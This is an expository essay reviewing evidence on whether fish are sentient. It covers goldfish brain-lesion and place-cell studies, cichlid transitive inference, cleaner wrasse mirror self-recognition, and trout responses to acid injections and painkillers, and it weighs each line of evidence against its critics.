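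According to Woodruff, researchers have also found allocentric memory in Siamese fighting fish, gobies and black mollies, so it is not peculiar to goldfish.

### A replication that disagrees

The division of labour between Dl and Dm is less certain than the Seville results suggest. Givon, Altsuler-Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral and medial telencephalic pallium lesions impair spatial memory in goldfish*, trained goldfish in both kinds of task and retested them after damaging one region or the other. Damage to the lateral pallium, which includes Dl, reduced success in the grid task but not in the plus-shaped maze. Damage to the medial pallium, which includes Dm, reduced success in both.

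The grid results may be partly compatible. In Seville, the fish learned the grid task after surgery and could find another way to solve it, while Givon and colleagues tested whether fish remembered what they had learned before surgery. This difference in timing can't explain the plus-shaped maze results, because both laboratories trained the fish before damaging the brain. Earlier work by Saito and Watanabe had also linked spatial learning to the medial pallium, and *Neural substrates involved in the cognitive information processing in teleost fish* lists it alongside the studies that favour Dl.

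Differences in the injuries may explain some of the disagreement. *The neural substrate of navigation using hydrostatic cues in goldfish*, a study of how fish judge depth, found that the size of an injury was only weakly related to the loss of performance, possibly because the injuries were measured imprecisely. It also notes that researchers disagree on how to divide up the goldfish telencephalon. An injury can also cut fibres that only pass through a region, and a fish that fails a test may have stopped searching rather than forgotten the place. The evidence that the telencephalon as a whole supports map-like learning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Dl alone does.

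### Learning across a gap

Dl also seems to matter when a fish has to connect events separated in time. In delay conditioning, a signal such as a light is still on when the outcome arrives. In trace conditioning, the signal ends before the outcome arrives, and the animal presumably connects the two by keeping some trace of the signal in its brain.

Salas and colleagues describe a test in which a light warns a goldfish of a mild shock, and the fish learns to pull its eye back before the shock comes. The cerebellum is essential for this learning. Fish without one had learned nothing after 300 pairings of light and shock, though they still pulled the eye back when the shock came. The telencephalon matters only if there is a gap between the light and the shock. Together with the avoidance experiments, these results show a clear difference between the roles of the cerebellum and the telencephalon.

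| Task | After damage to Dm | After damage to Dl |
|---|---|---|
| Eye withdrawal, no gap | Normal | Normal |
| Eye withdrawal, with a gap | Normal | Impaired |
| Avoidance, no gap | Impaired | Normal |
| Avoidance, with a gap | Impaired | Impaired |

General sickness or weakness does not easily explain this pattern, because each injury spares an ability that the other disrupts. The pattern also matches the effects of damage to the amygdala and hippocampus in mammals. Cod and halibut can also learn across a time gap, but that alone does not show that they need Dl to do so.

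Trace conditioning interests consciousness researchers because of an experiment that Robert Clark and Larry Squire published in 1998. Volunteers watched a silent film while they heard two sounds, one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards they answered questions about what they had noticed. In the trace version, only people who had noticed which sound came before the puff learned to blink in time. In the delay version, people who had not noticed also learned. Patients with damage to the hippocampus could learn the delay version but not the trace version.

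Later work has cast doubt on trace conditioning as a sign of awareness. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks argued in 2002 that questions asked afterwards are a poor measure of what people noticed at the time, and that there was little convincing evidence that people learn even the delay version without awareness. In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues reported trace conditioning in people who were asleep. The sleepers learned to sniff differently at tones that had come before pleasant or unpleasant smells, and still did so after waking, though they didn't remember learning it. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found trace conditioning in some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. These patients may have been conscious after all, or trace conditioning may not require consciousness.

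Even if Clark and Squire were right, by "awareness" they meant knowing that one event predicts another, which is closer to access consciousness than to experience. Volunteers who didn't notice the connection still heard the sounds and felt the puffs of air. Likewise, a fish that can't learn to connect a light with a shock that follows after a gap might still experience both, and a fish that can learn this might experience neither.

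### Neurons that signal place and direction

Recordings from swimming fish show that some neurons in the telencephalon carry information useful for navigation. In mammals, a place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one particular spot. Other neurons respond to the direction of the head or to nearby boundaries. Rodríguez and colleagues describe several similar findings in fish:

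- **Place:** Canfield and Mizumori found neurons in Dl of cichlids and goldfish that seemed to fire more in certain locations.
- **Direction:** Takahashi and colleagues found neurons in the pallium of rainbow trout that fired when the head pointed a particular way.
- **Boundaries and movement:** Vinepinsky and colleagues found neurons in the goldfish's Dl that fired more as the fish neared the edge of the tank, and others whose activity varied with its speed and direction.

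In 2023, Cohen and colleagues reported a more specific kind of boundary signal in the central part of the goldfish telencephalon. Each neuron fired most when a wall was close by in that neuron's preferred direction. Together, such neurons could indicate where the fish was in the tank. Their location in the centre of the telencephalon is another reason to doubt that navigation depends on Dl alone.

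The clearest evidence of place cells comes from zebrafish larvae. In 2024, Yang and colleagues used a microscope that follows a larva as it swims, and recorded activity throughout its brain. Place cells were concentrated in the telencephalon, and the researchers could work out the larva's position from their combined activity. This activity depended on both landmarks and the larva's own movements, and its pattern changed when the larva entered a different environment. In *Fish welfare in a changing world* (2026), Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues see this discovery as a sign that the mechanisms of spatial memory are ancient and similar in fish, birds and mammals.

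Recordings show that the intact brain contains spatial information, and fish need some of this tissue to navigate, as the effects of injuries show. But nobody has yet shown that silencing the place cells themselves impairs navigation.

These signals are not direct evidence of experience. In rats, place cells become active in sequence during dreamless sleep, as if the animal were running along a route. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that computer models based on such neurons can plan routes and take shortcuts, and that this can be explained without mental states.

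### Reflexes, or a loss of experience?

Key thinks that fish without a forebrain escape by reflex, so their escapes are not evidence of pain, and that avoidance is a reflex that a signal has come to trigger.

Escape cannot be evidence that the *pallium* produces pain, so the first part of this argument is sound as far as it goes. But the claim that all behaviour remaining after the removal is reflexive is much less convincing. Durán's goldfish, which had no telencephalon, learned which of 25 feeders held food, from four starting points, in an arrangement that kept rotating. This was not a reflex, though they may have done it without feeling anything.

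Key's argument also assumes that a fish without a forebrain feels nothing. On Merker's theory, which places the basis of experience in the midbrain, such a fish might still be conscious. Its behaviour can't show whether it is, because a fish that never felt anything, one that had lost its feelings and one that still had them could all dart away from a net in the same way.

In *The fish in the creek is sentient*, Woodruff starts from what the fish lose and argues that map-like memory is a form of declarative memory, the kind that people use to recall facts and events. Declarative memory goes with consciousness in humans, so Woodruff concludes that fish with map-like memory are probably sentient too. In Woodruff's account, the tectum gives a fish a point of view, and the pallium adds a world that stays the same as the fish moves around in it. Rey Planellas and colleagues similarly suggest that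 an animal that can place itself on such a map has something like a third-person view of itself.

The inference from memory to experience is weak. People call a memory declarative partly because they can describe what they remember, whereas a goldfish only shows that it can use the information. Losing an ability to learn is also a poor guide to where experience arises. Removing a goldfish's cerebellum disrupts its learned fear, eye conditioning and ability to find food in a maze, but few people would conclude that the cerebellum makes a fish conscious, and people born without one are conscious.

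The case of a human patient, Henry Molaison, raises a similar problem for Dl and Dm. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and most of the amygdala from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison could then form almost no new lasting memories, but he remained talkative and plainly conscious for the next 55 years. If Dl and Dm do only what the hippocampus and amygdala do, a fish might lose both and still have experiences. However, in tests published in 1985, Molaison did not describe even intense heat as painful, which gives some support to Woodruff's suggestion about Dm.

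Woodruff replies that Dl may do more than a hippocampus and also perform some functions of the surrounding cortex, because in fish it connects directly with the anterior thalamus, which Woodruff says the mammalian hippocampus does not. But Woodruff counts the subiculum as part of the hippocampus, and in mammals the subiculum does send fibres directly to the anterior thalamus. Since the cichlid atlas matched part of Dl with the subiculum, a hippocampus-like Dl would be expected to have this connection. A better reason to think that Dl does more than store memories is that upper Dl resembles the neighbouring cortex in both its genes and its visual input.

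## How flexible is fish behaviour, and what does flexibility show?

A goldfish that takes a new route to a familiar place is adapting what it has learned to a new situation. Some critics say fish behave too inflexibly to be conscious, and their opponents often reply with examples like this. But flexible behaviour is evidence of consciousness only if there is some reason to think the two are linked. The philosopher Paula Droege and the biologist Victoria Braithwaite offer one in *A framework for investigating animal consciousness* (2015).

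### Flexibility and the present moment

Droege and Braithwaite propose that being conscious means representing the world as it is now. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who thought people experience things as present, and that this present includes a little of the immediate past and future. Without that span, nobody could hear the hum of cicadas as a continuing sound.

An animal can time its behaviour precisely without representing time. Thousands of marine palolo worms breed within the same two hours in late autumn. Their internal rhythms keep them in step, so they only have to respond to the right cue. Droege and Braithwaite think that an animal that can choose between several actions needs more than this, because it has to compare the current situation with the one it wants. It must therefore represent some things as present and others as absent. If consciousness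 is representing the present, an animal that makes such choices is conscious.

They list four signs of flexible behaviour and give examples of each in fish.

| Sign | Example | Weakness of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responding differently as circumstances change | Cleaner wrasse, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish, stroke clients with their fins to attract them, to calm predators, or to stop a client leaving after a bite | A cleaner has over 2,000 interactions a day in which to learn these responses by trial and error |
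| Responding appropriately to a new situation | Male cichlids seem to work out which of two rivals is weaker without having seen them fight each other | The fish may be using something simpler than inference |
| Changing the surroundings to reach a goal | A six-bar wrasse carried a large food pellet about 75 centimetres and smashed it on a particular rock | The evidence is anecdotal |
| Representing something absent | Gobies learn the layout of the shore at high tide, and at low tide escape predators by jumping into neighbouring pools they can't see | People can also use some memories without being aware of them |

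Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, treat the first sign as covering the other three. They also distinguish flexibility from mere variability. An animal is flexible if it can give up a response that used to be correct when a better one becomes available. By this stricter standard, they no longer count a goldfish as flexible when it uses familiar landmarks to find food in a new maze, because it only reuses information it already has. The earlier chapter had used very similar behaviour as an example of the fourth sign, so the criteria are not yet stable enough for different researchers to apply consistently.

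To test the stricter kind of flexibility, the team gave 12 zebrafish a maze with three equally long routes to food. The fish took the first turn half the time and the last turn 42% of the time, and mostly ignored the middle one. The team planned to turn the middle route into a shortcut and see whether the fish abandoned their habit, but Braithwaite died in 2019, before they could do this.

One of the theory's two main weaknesses is its claim that flexible action requires representations. Favela (2017), in *Mental representations are not necessary for fish consciousness*, argues that animals can act directly on information in their surroundings. For example, a moving animal can tell how far away things are without first building an internal picture, because nearby objects shift across its view faster than distant ones. Favela concludes only that the experience of fish need not consist of mental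 images, not that fish feel nothing. Woodruff replies that if the surroundings supply everything an animal needs for action, it is unclear why Favela credits fish with experience at all.

Favela's account works better for dodging a predator than for jumping into a pool the fish can't see. The more serious weakness in the argument is the step from representing the present to having experiences. A satellite navigation system compares a car's current position with its destination and finds a new route when the driver misses a turn, but few people think it is conscious. Droege and Braithwaite could reply that it does not represent anything in the relevant sense, but they leave open what that sense is. Droege and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to explain why flexible behaviour requires subjective experience, and they explain it by describing consciousness in terms of its function.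 Anyone who doubts that description can accept every example in the table and still doubt that fish are conscious.

Even without the theory, flexible behaviour may be useful evidence of consciousness if people can do the same things only when they are aware. Researchers have to check this separately for each ability.

### Cichlids that watch fights

The best-known example of the second sign comes from a 2007 experiment by Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald. They used *Astatotilapia burtoni*, a small African cichlid whose males fight over territory. A male that could judge its rivals by watching them would avoid some harmful fights.

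Each bystander watched fights among five other males, housed in separate units around it. It saw A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E. The researchers then let it choose between two males it had never seen fight each other. The choice between A and E was easier, because A had only won and E had only lost. The choice between B and D was harder, because each had beaten one rival and lost to another. In both tests, the bystanders tended to go towards the weaker male, so they somehow told B and D apart. Droege and Braithwaite think they did so to assert dominance, while Lloyd, in *Fish Capable of Human-like Logic*, describes the weaker male as the safer companion.

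Transitive inference is the ability to work out that if B is stronger than C, and C is stronger than D, then B is stronger than D. *Fish can determine their social rank by observation alone, study finds* (2007) reports the researchers' view that their study provided the first direct evidence that fish can use logical reasoning to work out their place in a pecking order.

Allen-Hermanson (2017) suggests in *Battlefish contention* that the bystanders may simply have seen which males looked weaker. A male's bright colours gradually fade after a defeat. Before the experiment, the males had lived in shared tanks, where they could hold territories and probably fight. If D had done badly there, it might have looked duller than B before the bystander saw either fight. Allen-Hermanson asks whether bystanders that had watched no fights would have made the same choices, and whether trained bystanders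 would have ignored colour if it did not match a male's fighting record.

Woodruff reads the objection slightly differently, as saying that the bystanders had already learned the males' ranks in the shared tanks. He replies that an experiment could settle the matter and that he is not inclined to change his mind without one. But his reply does not address the point about colour, which would apply even if a bystander had never met the other males. A test with untrained bystanders would address both versions of the objection. Until someone does that test, the original experiment is suggestive but not decisive.

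Even if the fish learned only from the staged fights, they may not have reasoned about them. Suppose a bystander keeps a rough score for each male, raising it after a win and lowering it after a loss, but by less when the result is unsurprising. A soon has a high score and E a low one, so B loses little when A beats it, and D gains little by beating E. After several rounds of fights, B has a higher score than D, although each has won as often as it has lost. The bystander can then choose correctly without putting the five males in order. Allen-Hermanson notes that researchers still can't decide whether reasoning or simpler learning explains transitive inference in animals generally.

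Woodruff connects transitive inference to consciousness through declarative memory, as he does with map-like memory. In 2005 Christine Smith and Larry Squire linked success in a human version of the task to awareness of the order. But Allen-Hermanson cites two other studies, published in 2005 and 2008, in which people chose correctly without being aware of the order. So even if a fish's success in this task did depend on inference, it would not show that the fish was conscious.

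### Attention in archerfish

Archerfish are good subjects for studying attention because they shoot at what they choose. They respond faster to cued targets and search a scene much as people do. In 2013 Ingo Rischawy and Stefan Schuster gave archerfish and people matched tasks of finding a target among other stationary objects. Both took longer when there were more objects, and each extra object added about four times as much time in a harder version of the task.

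People find a distinctive target, such as one red dot among green dots, almost as quickly in a group of thirty objects as in a group of five. This effect is called pop-out. In 2015 Mor Ben-Tov and colleagues found it in archerfish looking for a target that moved differently from the objects around it. They also found neurons in the optic tectum whose response to an object depended on how the surrounding objects moved, which could help to explain the effect.

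These results show that an animal without a neocortex can search selectively. It is less clear whether they are evidence of experience. Woodruff says that Stauffer accused him, in *Similar anatomy does not imply comparable function* (2017), of using selective attention too freely as a criterion for sentience. Woodruff replies that he did not intend this, and accepts that attention can guide behaviour unconsciously in both fish and people. He maintains only that some forms of attention are accompanied by experience, and he counts pop-out as one of these, following a classification by Christof Koch and colleagues.

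That classification describes what usually happens in people with normal sight, but an experiment on blindsight suggests that it doesn't always hold. In 1999 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz tested a man with blindsight in part of his visual field. He responded faster to targets in the blind area when a cue had indicated where to expect them, even though he was not visually aware of the targets. The cue worked whether it was a symbol he could see or a stimulus in the blind area. His responses were similar to those of the archerfish in the cueing experiments. He had normal experience in the rest of his visual field, so his case does not show that a creature with no experience could attend in this way. But it shows that faster responses to a cued target are not a reliable sign that an animal sees the target consciously.

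### Remembering for a few seconds

Mason and Lavery (2022) report in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that people with blindsight can reach for an object they say they can't see and open their hand to about the right width, but not if they have to wait two seconds after the object has gone. They can also reach around an obstacle in the blind area, but not after a two-second delay. Some people who have lost conscious touch show a similar pattern. This makes working memory, the ability to hold information for a short time while using it, a more promising sign of awareness than attention is.

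Woodruff cites two experiments that suggest fish have short-term memory. In 1974 Ohnishi showed goldfish which arm of a Y-shaped maze contained a reward by forcing them to enter it. The fish could still choose the correct arm after a delay. In 2003 Creson and colleagues used a T-shaped maze to test black mollies, which tend to enter the arm they did not visit last time, even without a reward. To alternate like this, a fish has to remember its last choice. The design also let the researchers separate this short-term memory from the fish's longer-lasting knowledge of the maze.

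*Learning, memory, cognition, and the question of sentience in fish* (Gerlai, 2017) describes an experiment in which angelfish could tell a larger group of items from a smaller one. They could do this both when the groups were in view and after the groups had disappeared, when they had to remember which place had more. Gerlai considers this clear evidence that the fish represent quantities, but not evidence that they are aware of doing so.

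Fish in the maze experiments may have got through the delay without remembering anything, by keeping their bodies pointed towards the correct side. Researchers can rule this out by making the fish turn around or swim somewhere else before choosing. Angelfish that compare two hidden groups are less likely to be using this trick, but they could still begin to favour one side before the groups disappear. The crow experiments avoided the problem by revealing how to answer only after the delay. A similar task for fish would be a much stronger test.

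The human evidence is also less clear than the blindsight cases suggest. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues briefly showed people a tilted pattern, followed by a mask that often prevented them from seeing it. Several seconds later, the subjects judged which way a second pattern was tilted relative to the first. They did better than chance even when they reported not having seen the first pattern. Some psychologists think these people had a faint experience of the pattern, or made an early guess and remembered that instead. Mason and Lavery say the role of awareness in working memory is still being researched and debated, and they think it is too early to recommend particular tasks for animals.

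### Cleaner wrasse and the mirror

In the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970, researchers mark an animal's body in a place it can see only in a mirror. If the animal then examines or tries to remove the mark on its body, they conclude that it recognises its reflection. Chimpanzees pass, and researchers have also reported successes in dolphins, elephants and magpies.

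In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported a positive result for cleaner wrasse on the mark test. They chose this species because it feeds by looking for parasites on other fish, and so should notice an unusual spot. A cleaner that mistook its reflection for another fish with a parasite should bite the mirror, which would count as failure.

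At first the wrasse attacked their reflections. Over the following days they became less aggressive and made odd movements in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down. The researchers then injected a coloured mark under the skin of the throat. A wrasse can scrape its throat on the bottom of the tank, as many fish do when something irritates their skin. Three of the four fish with a coloured mark did this after seeing themselves in the mirror.

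The primatologist Frans de Waal was not convinced. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), he described the fish's reactions as hard to interpret. Some fish repeated unusual movements up to 400 times a day, but he thought it was speculative to say they were testing how the reflection responded. He also thought it generous to count scraping as self-inspection, since the fish had not touched the mark as an ape might with its hand or an elephant with its trunk. Other critics suggested that the injection might irritate the skin, or that a fish might scrape its throat after seeing what looked like a parasite on another fish.

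Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tested these explanations. All 14 new fish with a brown mark scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. This makes irritation unlikely, because an irritating mark should also have made them scrape without a mirror, as marks injected deeper did. Seeing another fish with a brown mark did not make them scrape, and neither did having a blue or green mark themselves. The last result suggests that the fish were reacting to something that looked like a parasite, not to just any change in their appearance. It also shows that a species could easily fail the test because the mark does not interest it.

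In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, a 2023 study by the same team, all ten fish passed the usual mark test, scraping their throats about three times an hour. None had scraped before being marked, or after being marked but before they could see the mirror. The team also showed the fish photographs. According to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a 2024 review, the fish attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers alike before they had seen a mirror. Afterwards they were much less aggressive towards the photographs of themselves.

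This change could mean only that the fish had got used to a familiar face, as territorial animals often do with neighbours. Two further results are harder to explain that way. *Self-Aware Cleaner Fish*, from the University of Texas Marine Science Institute, reports that the fish tolerated their own face on a stranger's body but attacked a stranger's face on their own body, so they were relying on the face. And when a photograph showed a parasite-like mark on their own throat, they tried to rub it off their own bodies, but not when the mark was on a stranger.

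The fish might, however, have learned during the mirror test to associate a mark on that particular face with a mark on their own throat. If so, their reactions to the photographs would show that they remembered the association, not that they had a concept of themselves. But learning that what happens to the fish in the mirror also happens to one's own body is at least part of recognising oneself.

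### How fast do they recognise themselves?

Most mark tests give an animal days or weeks with a mirror before adding the mark. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, instead marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, then introduced one and recorded how the fish responded.

Seven of the nine fish began by attacking the reflection, usually for several minutes. The aggression then stopped, and all nine began to approach the mirror, line themselves up with it and watch the reflection as they moved. Each did this between 5 and 46 times. Six of the nine scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the fastest after about half an hour. All six began scraping only after they had stopped making these movements.

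Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw the mirror, because they think learning by association would take longer. The sequence of behaviour is good evidence that the fish stopped treating the reflection as a rival. The argument about speed is weaker, because half an hour of approaching a mirror and watching the result gives a fish many chances to learn how its movements correspond to the reflection. A sense of its own body may help the fish learn this, but that is different from already having an idea of itself as an individual.

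On the third and fourth days, three fish picked up pieces of shrimp, carried them upwards and dropped them near the mirror. They followed the shrimp down, touching the glass with their mouths. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were using the food to explore how the mirror worked, and Osaka Metropolitan University's *Cleaner fish show intelligence typical of mammals* (2026) presents the behaviour as a sign of mammal-like intelligence. But a fish might also follow the falling shrimp because the reflection looks like a second piece of food.

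Largely the same researchers carried out all the main studies, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable. Still, the controls rule out the most obvious mistakes, and it is now more reasonable to accept than to deny that cleaner wrasse can use a mirror to find a mark on themselves.

### Recognising oneself and having experiences

Recognising oneself is not the same as being conscious. Most children don't pass the mark test until they are about 18 months to two years old, but few people think that a one-year-old feels nothing. Some people with dementia stop recognising themselves in mirrors but may still be frightened by the face they see. An animal that fails the test may also have a rich experience of its surroundings. De Waal and Alex Jordan, who co-wrote the 2019 study, reject the idea that self-awareness is all or nothing. According to Scientific American's *A Tiny Reef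 Fish Can Recognize Itself in a Mirror*, Jordan thinks the wrasse passed the test but does not claim that they have humanlike self-awareness.

It is less obvious whether an animal could pass the mirror test without any experience. Mason and Lavery argue that it could not, because a fish has to match the movements it sees in the mirror with the movements it feels its body making. They conclude that it must be aware of both, and they call the wrasse results strong evidence against the view that fish have no experience at all.

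This conclusion assumes that the matching has to be conscious. The brain constantly compares the body's movements with sensory input, for example to keep a person upright, mostly without awareness. Recognising a mark on one's throat is more complicated than keeping one's balance, and people may be able to do it only consciously. But Mason and Lavery acknowledge that nobody has studied self-recognition in subjects who lack awareness, and that doing so is probably impossible. The mark test therefore lacks the kind of human evidence that makes working memory interesting.

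Mason and Lavery also point out that the test is about sight and the sense of one's own body, so passing it would reveal nothing about pain. They suggest a version in which one kind of mark is first paired with discomfort and another is not. Researchers would then put each mark, now harmless, where the fish could see it directly. If the fish reacted differently to the two, that might show it remembered how each had felt.

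### Which abilities fail without awareness?

In *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, Waldhorn (2019) reviewed 53 features that researchers have proposed as signs of feeling in animals and asked which of them people can show unconsciously. Mason and Lavery did a similar review.

| Ability | Can people do it without awareness? |
|---|---|
| Telling two stimuli apart while they are present | Yes, including in blindsight |
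| Directing attention to an expected place | Yes, in at least one person with blindsight |
| Choosing correctly in transitive inference tasks | Apparently, though studies disagree |
| Using information after a delay | Usually not in blindsight, but some experiments suggest that it is possible |
| Recognising oneself in a mirror | Unknown |

Working memory is therefore the most useful sign of awareness among these abilities, although experiments on it in fish have received much less attention than those on cichlids and mirrors. Mason and Lavery also suggest testing confidence. People with blindsight are often unwilling to bet on their guesses, even when most of them are right. Researchers could let a fish skip trials and penalise wrong answers. If it skipped the trials it was likely to get wrong, its behaviour would be less like that of someone with blindsight.

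Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023) recommend looking instead for both conscious and unconscious processing in the same animal. Browning and Birch also think that separating the two is the best way forward. A 2021 experiment by Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues shows how this could work. People and rhesus monkeys had to find a target that always appeared on the opposite side of the screen from a cue. When the cue stayed on long enough to see, they learned to look the other way and found the target faster. When it flashed by too quickly to see, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down.

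This method is useful because the cue has opposite effects on people depending on whether they are aware of it. A monkey that shows both effects is behaving as people do when they see the cue and when they don't. Archerfish already respond to cues, so they would be natural subjects for the same test. If very brief cues slowed them down and longer ones helped them, the results would be harder to dismiss as unconscious attention than those of the existing experiments.

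### Can one species stand for others?

Each of these experiments tested one or two species. Stauffer objects that signs of sentience in one species do not necessarily generalise to all teleosts, and Allen-Hermanson asks whether transitive inference in cichlids should lead us to expect it in goldfish. For species that nobody has tested directly, Woodruff recommends using the evolutionary tree to predict which are likely to share an ability, an approach proposed by the fish biologist Culum Brown.

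An ability is more likely to be widespread among teleosts if it has been found in distantly related species. Goldfish and zebrafish belong to one major branch of the teleosts, while cichlids, wrasse, archerfish and mollies belong to another. Both goldfish and mollies have shown working memory, so either their common ancestor had it or it evolved at least twice. In either case, it is likely to be widespread. Cichlids have shown transitive inference and, as Sogawa and colleagues note, so have cleaner wrasse. But these fish are on the same branch, so their success is weaker evidence that goldfish can do it.

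A fish's way of life, as well as its ancestry, affects how it performs on tests of flexibility. Droege and colleagues describe an experiment in which three-spined sticklebacks learned to use the direction of a current to find food. When the researchers reversed the current, fish from rivers adapted faster than fish of the same species from ponds. A test that suits fish from one habitat may therefore underestimate the flexibility of fish from another.

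The mark test is probably the hardest to generalise from, because cleaner wrasse spend their lives looking for small spots on skin and deal with the same individuals repeatedly. In 2018 Takashi Hotta and colleagues reported that a social cichlid, *Neolamprologus pulcher*, did not pass. The cichlid may be unable to recognise itself, or it may just have no interest in a mark on its body. One wrasse is enough to refute the claim that no fish can recognise itself, but whether most other species can is still an open question.

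## Do fish respond to injury in ways that reflexes cannot explain?

Key thinks that fish react to injury by reflex, while his opponents say that injured fish do things no reflex could produce. The answer depends partly on what counts as a reflex. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (2021) defines one as a short-term reaction that takes no account of the animal's other needs. By this definition, a goldfish that tolerates stronger shocks when it is hungry is not acting by reflex alone. But this does not answer Rose's point that complicated behaviour can be unconscious. *Can fish really feel pain?* (Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2014) supports that point with the new example of rats that have lost all of the brain above the midbrain. These rats struggle against a feeding tube, try to bite the syringe during an injection, and lick the spot afterwards. They keep their midbrain, though, which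 might be enough for experience on Merker's theory. Rose and colleagues also mention people who climb, eat or drive in their sleep, though it is debatable how unconscious such people are.

If an experiment rules out a fixed reflex, the fish may either feel pain or respond flexibly without feeling anything.

### Nociceptors and the shortage of slow fibres

Nociceptors are sensory neurons that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage the body. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle reported that 22 of the 58 receptors they tested on the head and face of rainbow trout were nociceptors. According to *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish* (2021), zebrafish nociceptors contain counterparts of human proteins that detect harmful stimuli.

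Mammals have two main kinds of nociceptive fibre. A-delta fibres have a thin coating of myelin, which speeds up their signals, and in people they produce the sharp first pain of a pinprick. C fibres have no myelin, so their signals are slower, and they produce the dull or burning pain that follows. C fibres are the most common kind in mammals, but Sneddon found that they made up only about 4% of the fibres in the nerve that serves a trout's face. Rose and colleagues link C fibres with excruciating pain in people and think that A-delta fibres in fish mainly trigger escape.

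Sneddon, Wolfenden and colleagues (2018) reply in *Ample evidence for fish sentience and pain* that A-delta fibres in fish respond to the same stimuli as C fibres in mammals. Even if they did not, the shortage of C fibres in fish would not rule out pain, because people can feel sharp pain through A-delta fibres alone. At most, the shortage suggests that fish have less slow, burning pain.

Nociceptors do not show that fish feel pain, either. Rose and colleagues give the example of hand surgery under local anaesthetic, in which the patient's nociceptors respond strongly but the patient feels nothing because the signals never reach the brain. In fish, the signals do reach the brain. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (Feinberg and Mallatt, 2013) describes recordings by Dunlop and Laming in trout and goldfish, in which a pin-prod caused activity from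 the spinal cord to the telencephalon. The touch of a brush did too, so activity in the telencephalon is not a specific sign of pain. The stronger response of the goldfish's Dm2 to intense shocks is more specific, but it does not show that the shocks felt bad.

### Acid in the lips of trout

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from experiments in which researchers injected trout with an irritant. Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, first taught 25 rainbow trout to come to a feeding ring when a light came on. Sneddon then anaesthetised all the fish and divided them into five groups of five:

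- **Acid:** 0.1 millilitres of 0.1% acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, in the lips.
- **Acid and morphine:** the same injection, plus morphine in a muscle.
- **Controls:** salt water in the lips, morphine alone, or handling without an injection.

The fish had half an hour to recover before Sneddon began to record their behaviour.

| Measure | Acid | Acid and morphine | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
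| Rocking from side to side on the gravel, per minute | 0.53 | 0.02 | None |
| Rubbing the lips on the gravel or tank walls, per minute | 0.80 | 0.09 | None |
| Gill beats per minute (about 52 beforehand) | 93 | About 67 | About 67 |
| Time before eating | About 170 minutes | About 80 minutes | About 80 minutes |

Sneddon compares the rocking to the repetitive movements of distressed primates and zoo animals, and the rubbing to how people rub an injury. She concludes that these behaviours are not simple reflexes and that fish can probably feel pain.

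Rose and colleagues give more weight to how little the irritant did. In a companion study that used acid or bee venom, the trout swam as much as before, did not hide, and ate within three hours. Salt water, which would hurt if injected into a person's lip, had no more effect than handling. But the trout were under anaesthetic during the injection, and any brief soreness could have passed before the recording began.

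They attribute the rocking to the anaesthetic, which they say had upset the fish's balance. In 2008 Newby and Stevens repeated the acid test without anaesthetic and saw no rocking. (Stevens is also a co-author of the review by Rose and colleagues.) However, all of Sneddon's fish had received the anaesthetic, and only those injected with acid rocked. The anaesthetic alone therefore cannot have caused the rocking, although it might have combined with the acid to cause it.

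The rubbing is also open to doubt. The fish injected with venom did not rub their lips, and Rose and colleagues ask why a fish would avoid eating to protect a sore mouth and then scrape it on gravel. But a person with a sore mouth might also rub it and still refuse food. More seriously, Newby and Stevens did not see the rubbing either. Rose and colleagues also object that Sneddon decided which behaviours indicated pain only after seeing them. A new experiment that specified the behaviours in advance would address this objection.

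Faster breathing has been easier to reproduce, and Newby and Stevens found it too. Acid leaking from the lips onto the gills could cause it. Even if it doesn't, breathing is largely automatic, so a change in its rate is weak evidence of feeling.

A later study of another species found weaker effects. *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* (2014) reports that gill rates rose when cod were injected with acid or capsaicin (the substance that makes chillies hot) or had a lip pierced by a hook, but not significantly more than when they were injected with salt water. Some of the treated cod used shelter less or hovered near the bottom. The signs of injury seen in trout may therefore not appear in other fish.

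### What do the painkillers show?

Sneddon's paper gives a morphine dose that works out at 3 grams per kilogram of body weight, hundreds of times more than vets normally give mammals. This may be a misprint. Even if it is correct, the drug probably did not make the fish too sluggish to rock or rub, because fish that received only morphine swam about as much as the other controls and began eating at about the same time.

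Another experiment makes a reflex explanation even less likely. Trout normally avoid an unfamiliar object and breathe faster when they see one. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle, in *Novel Object Test*, found that trout injected with acid spent most of their time close to the object. When they also received morphine, they moved away from it, as the controls did. Morphine restored a normal behaviour instead of suppressing an unusual one. A reflex triggered by acid in the lips would not explain why the trout stopped avoiding the object. The researchers suggest that the acid took up the fish's attention, but the blindsight experiments showed that attention can work without awareness.

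Key objects that morphine can act in the spinal cord or brainstem, where it might weaken the signals before they reach any region that could produce pain. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that stops nerves from carrying signals, raises the same problem even more clearly. In 2011 Mettam and colleagues found that it worked better in trout than two other painkillers, but blocking the nerves would reduce a fish's reactions whether or not it could feel pain.

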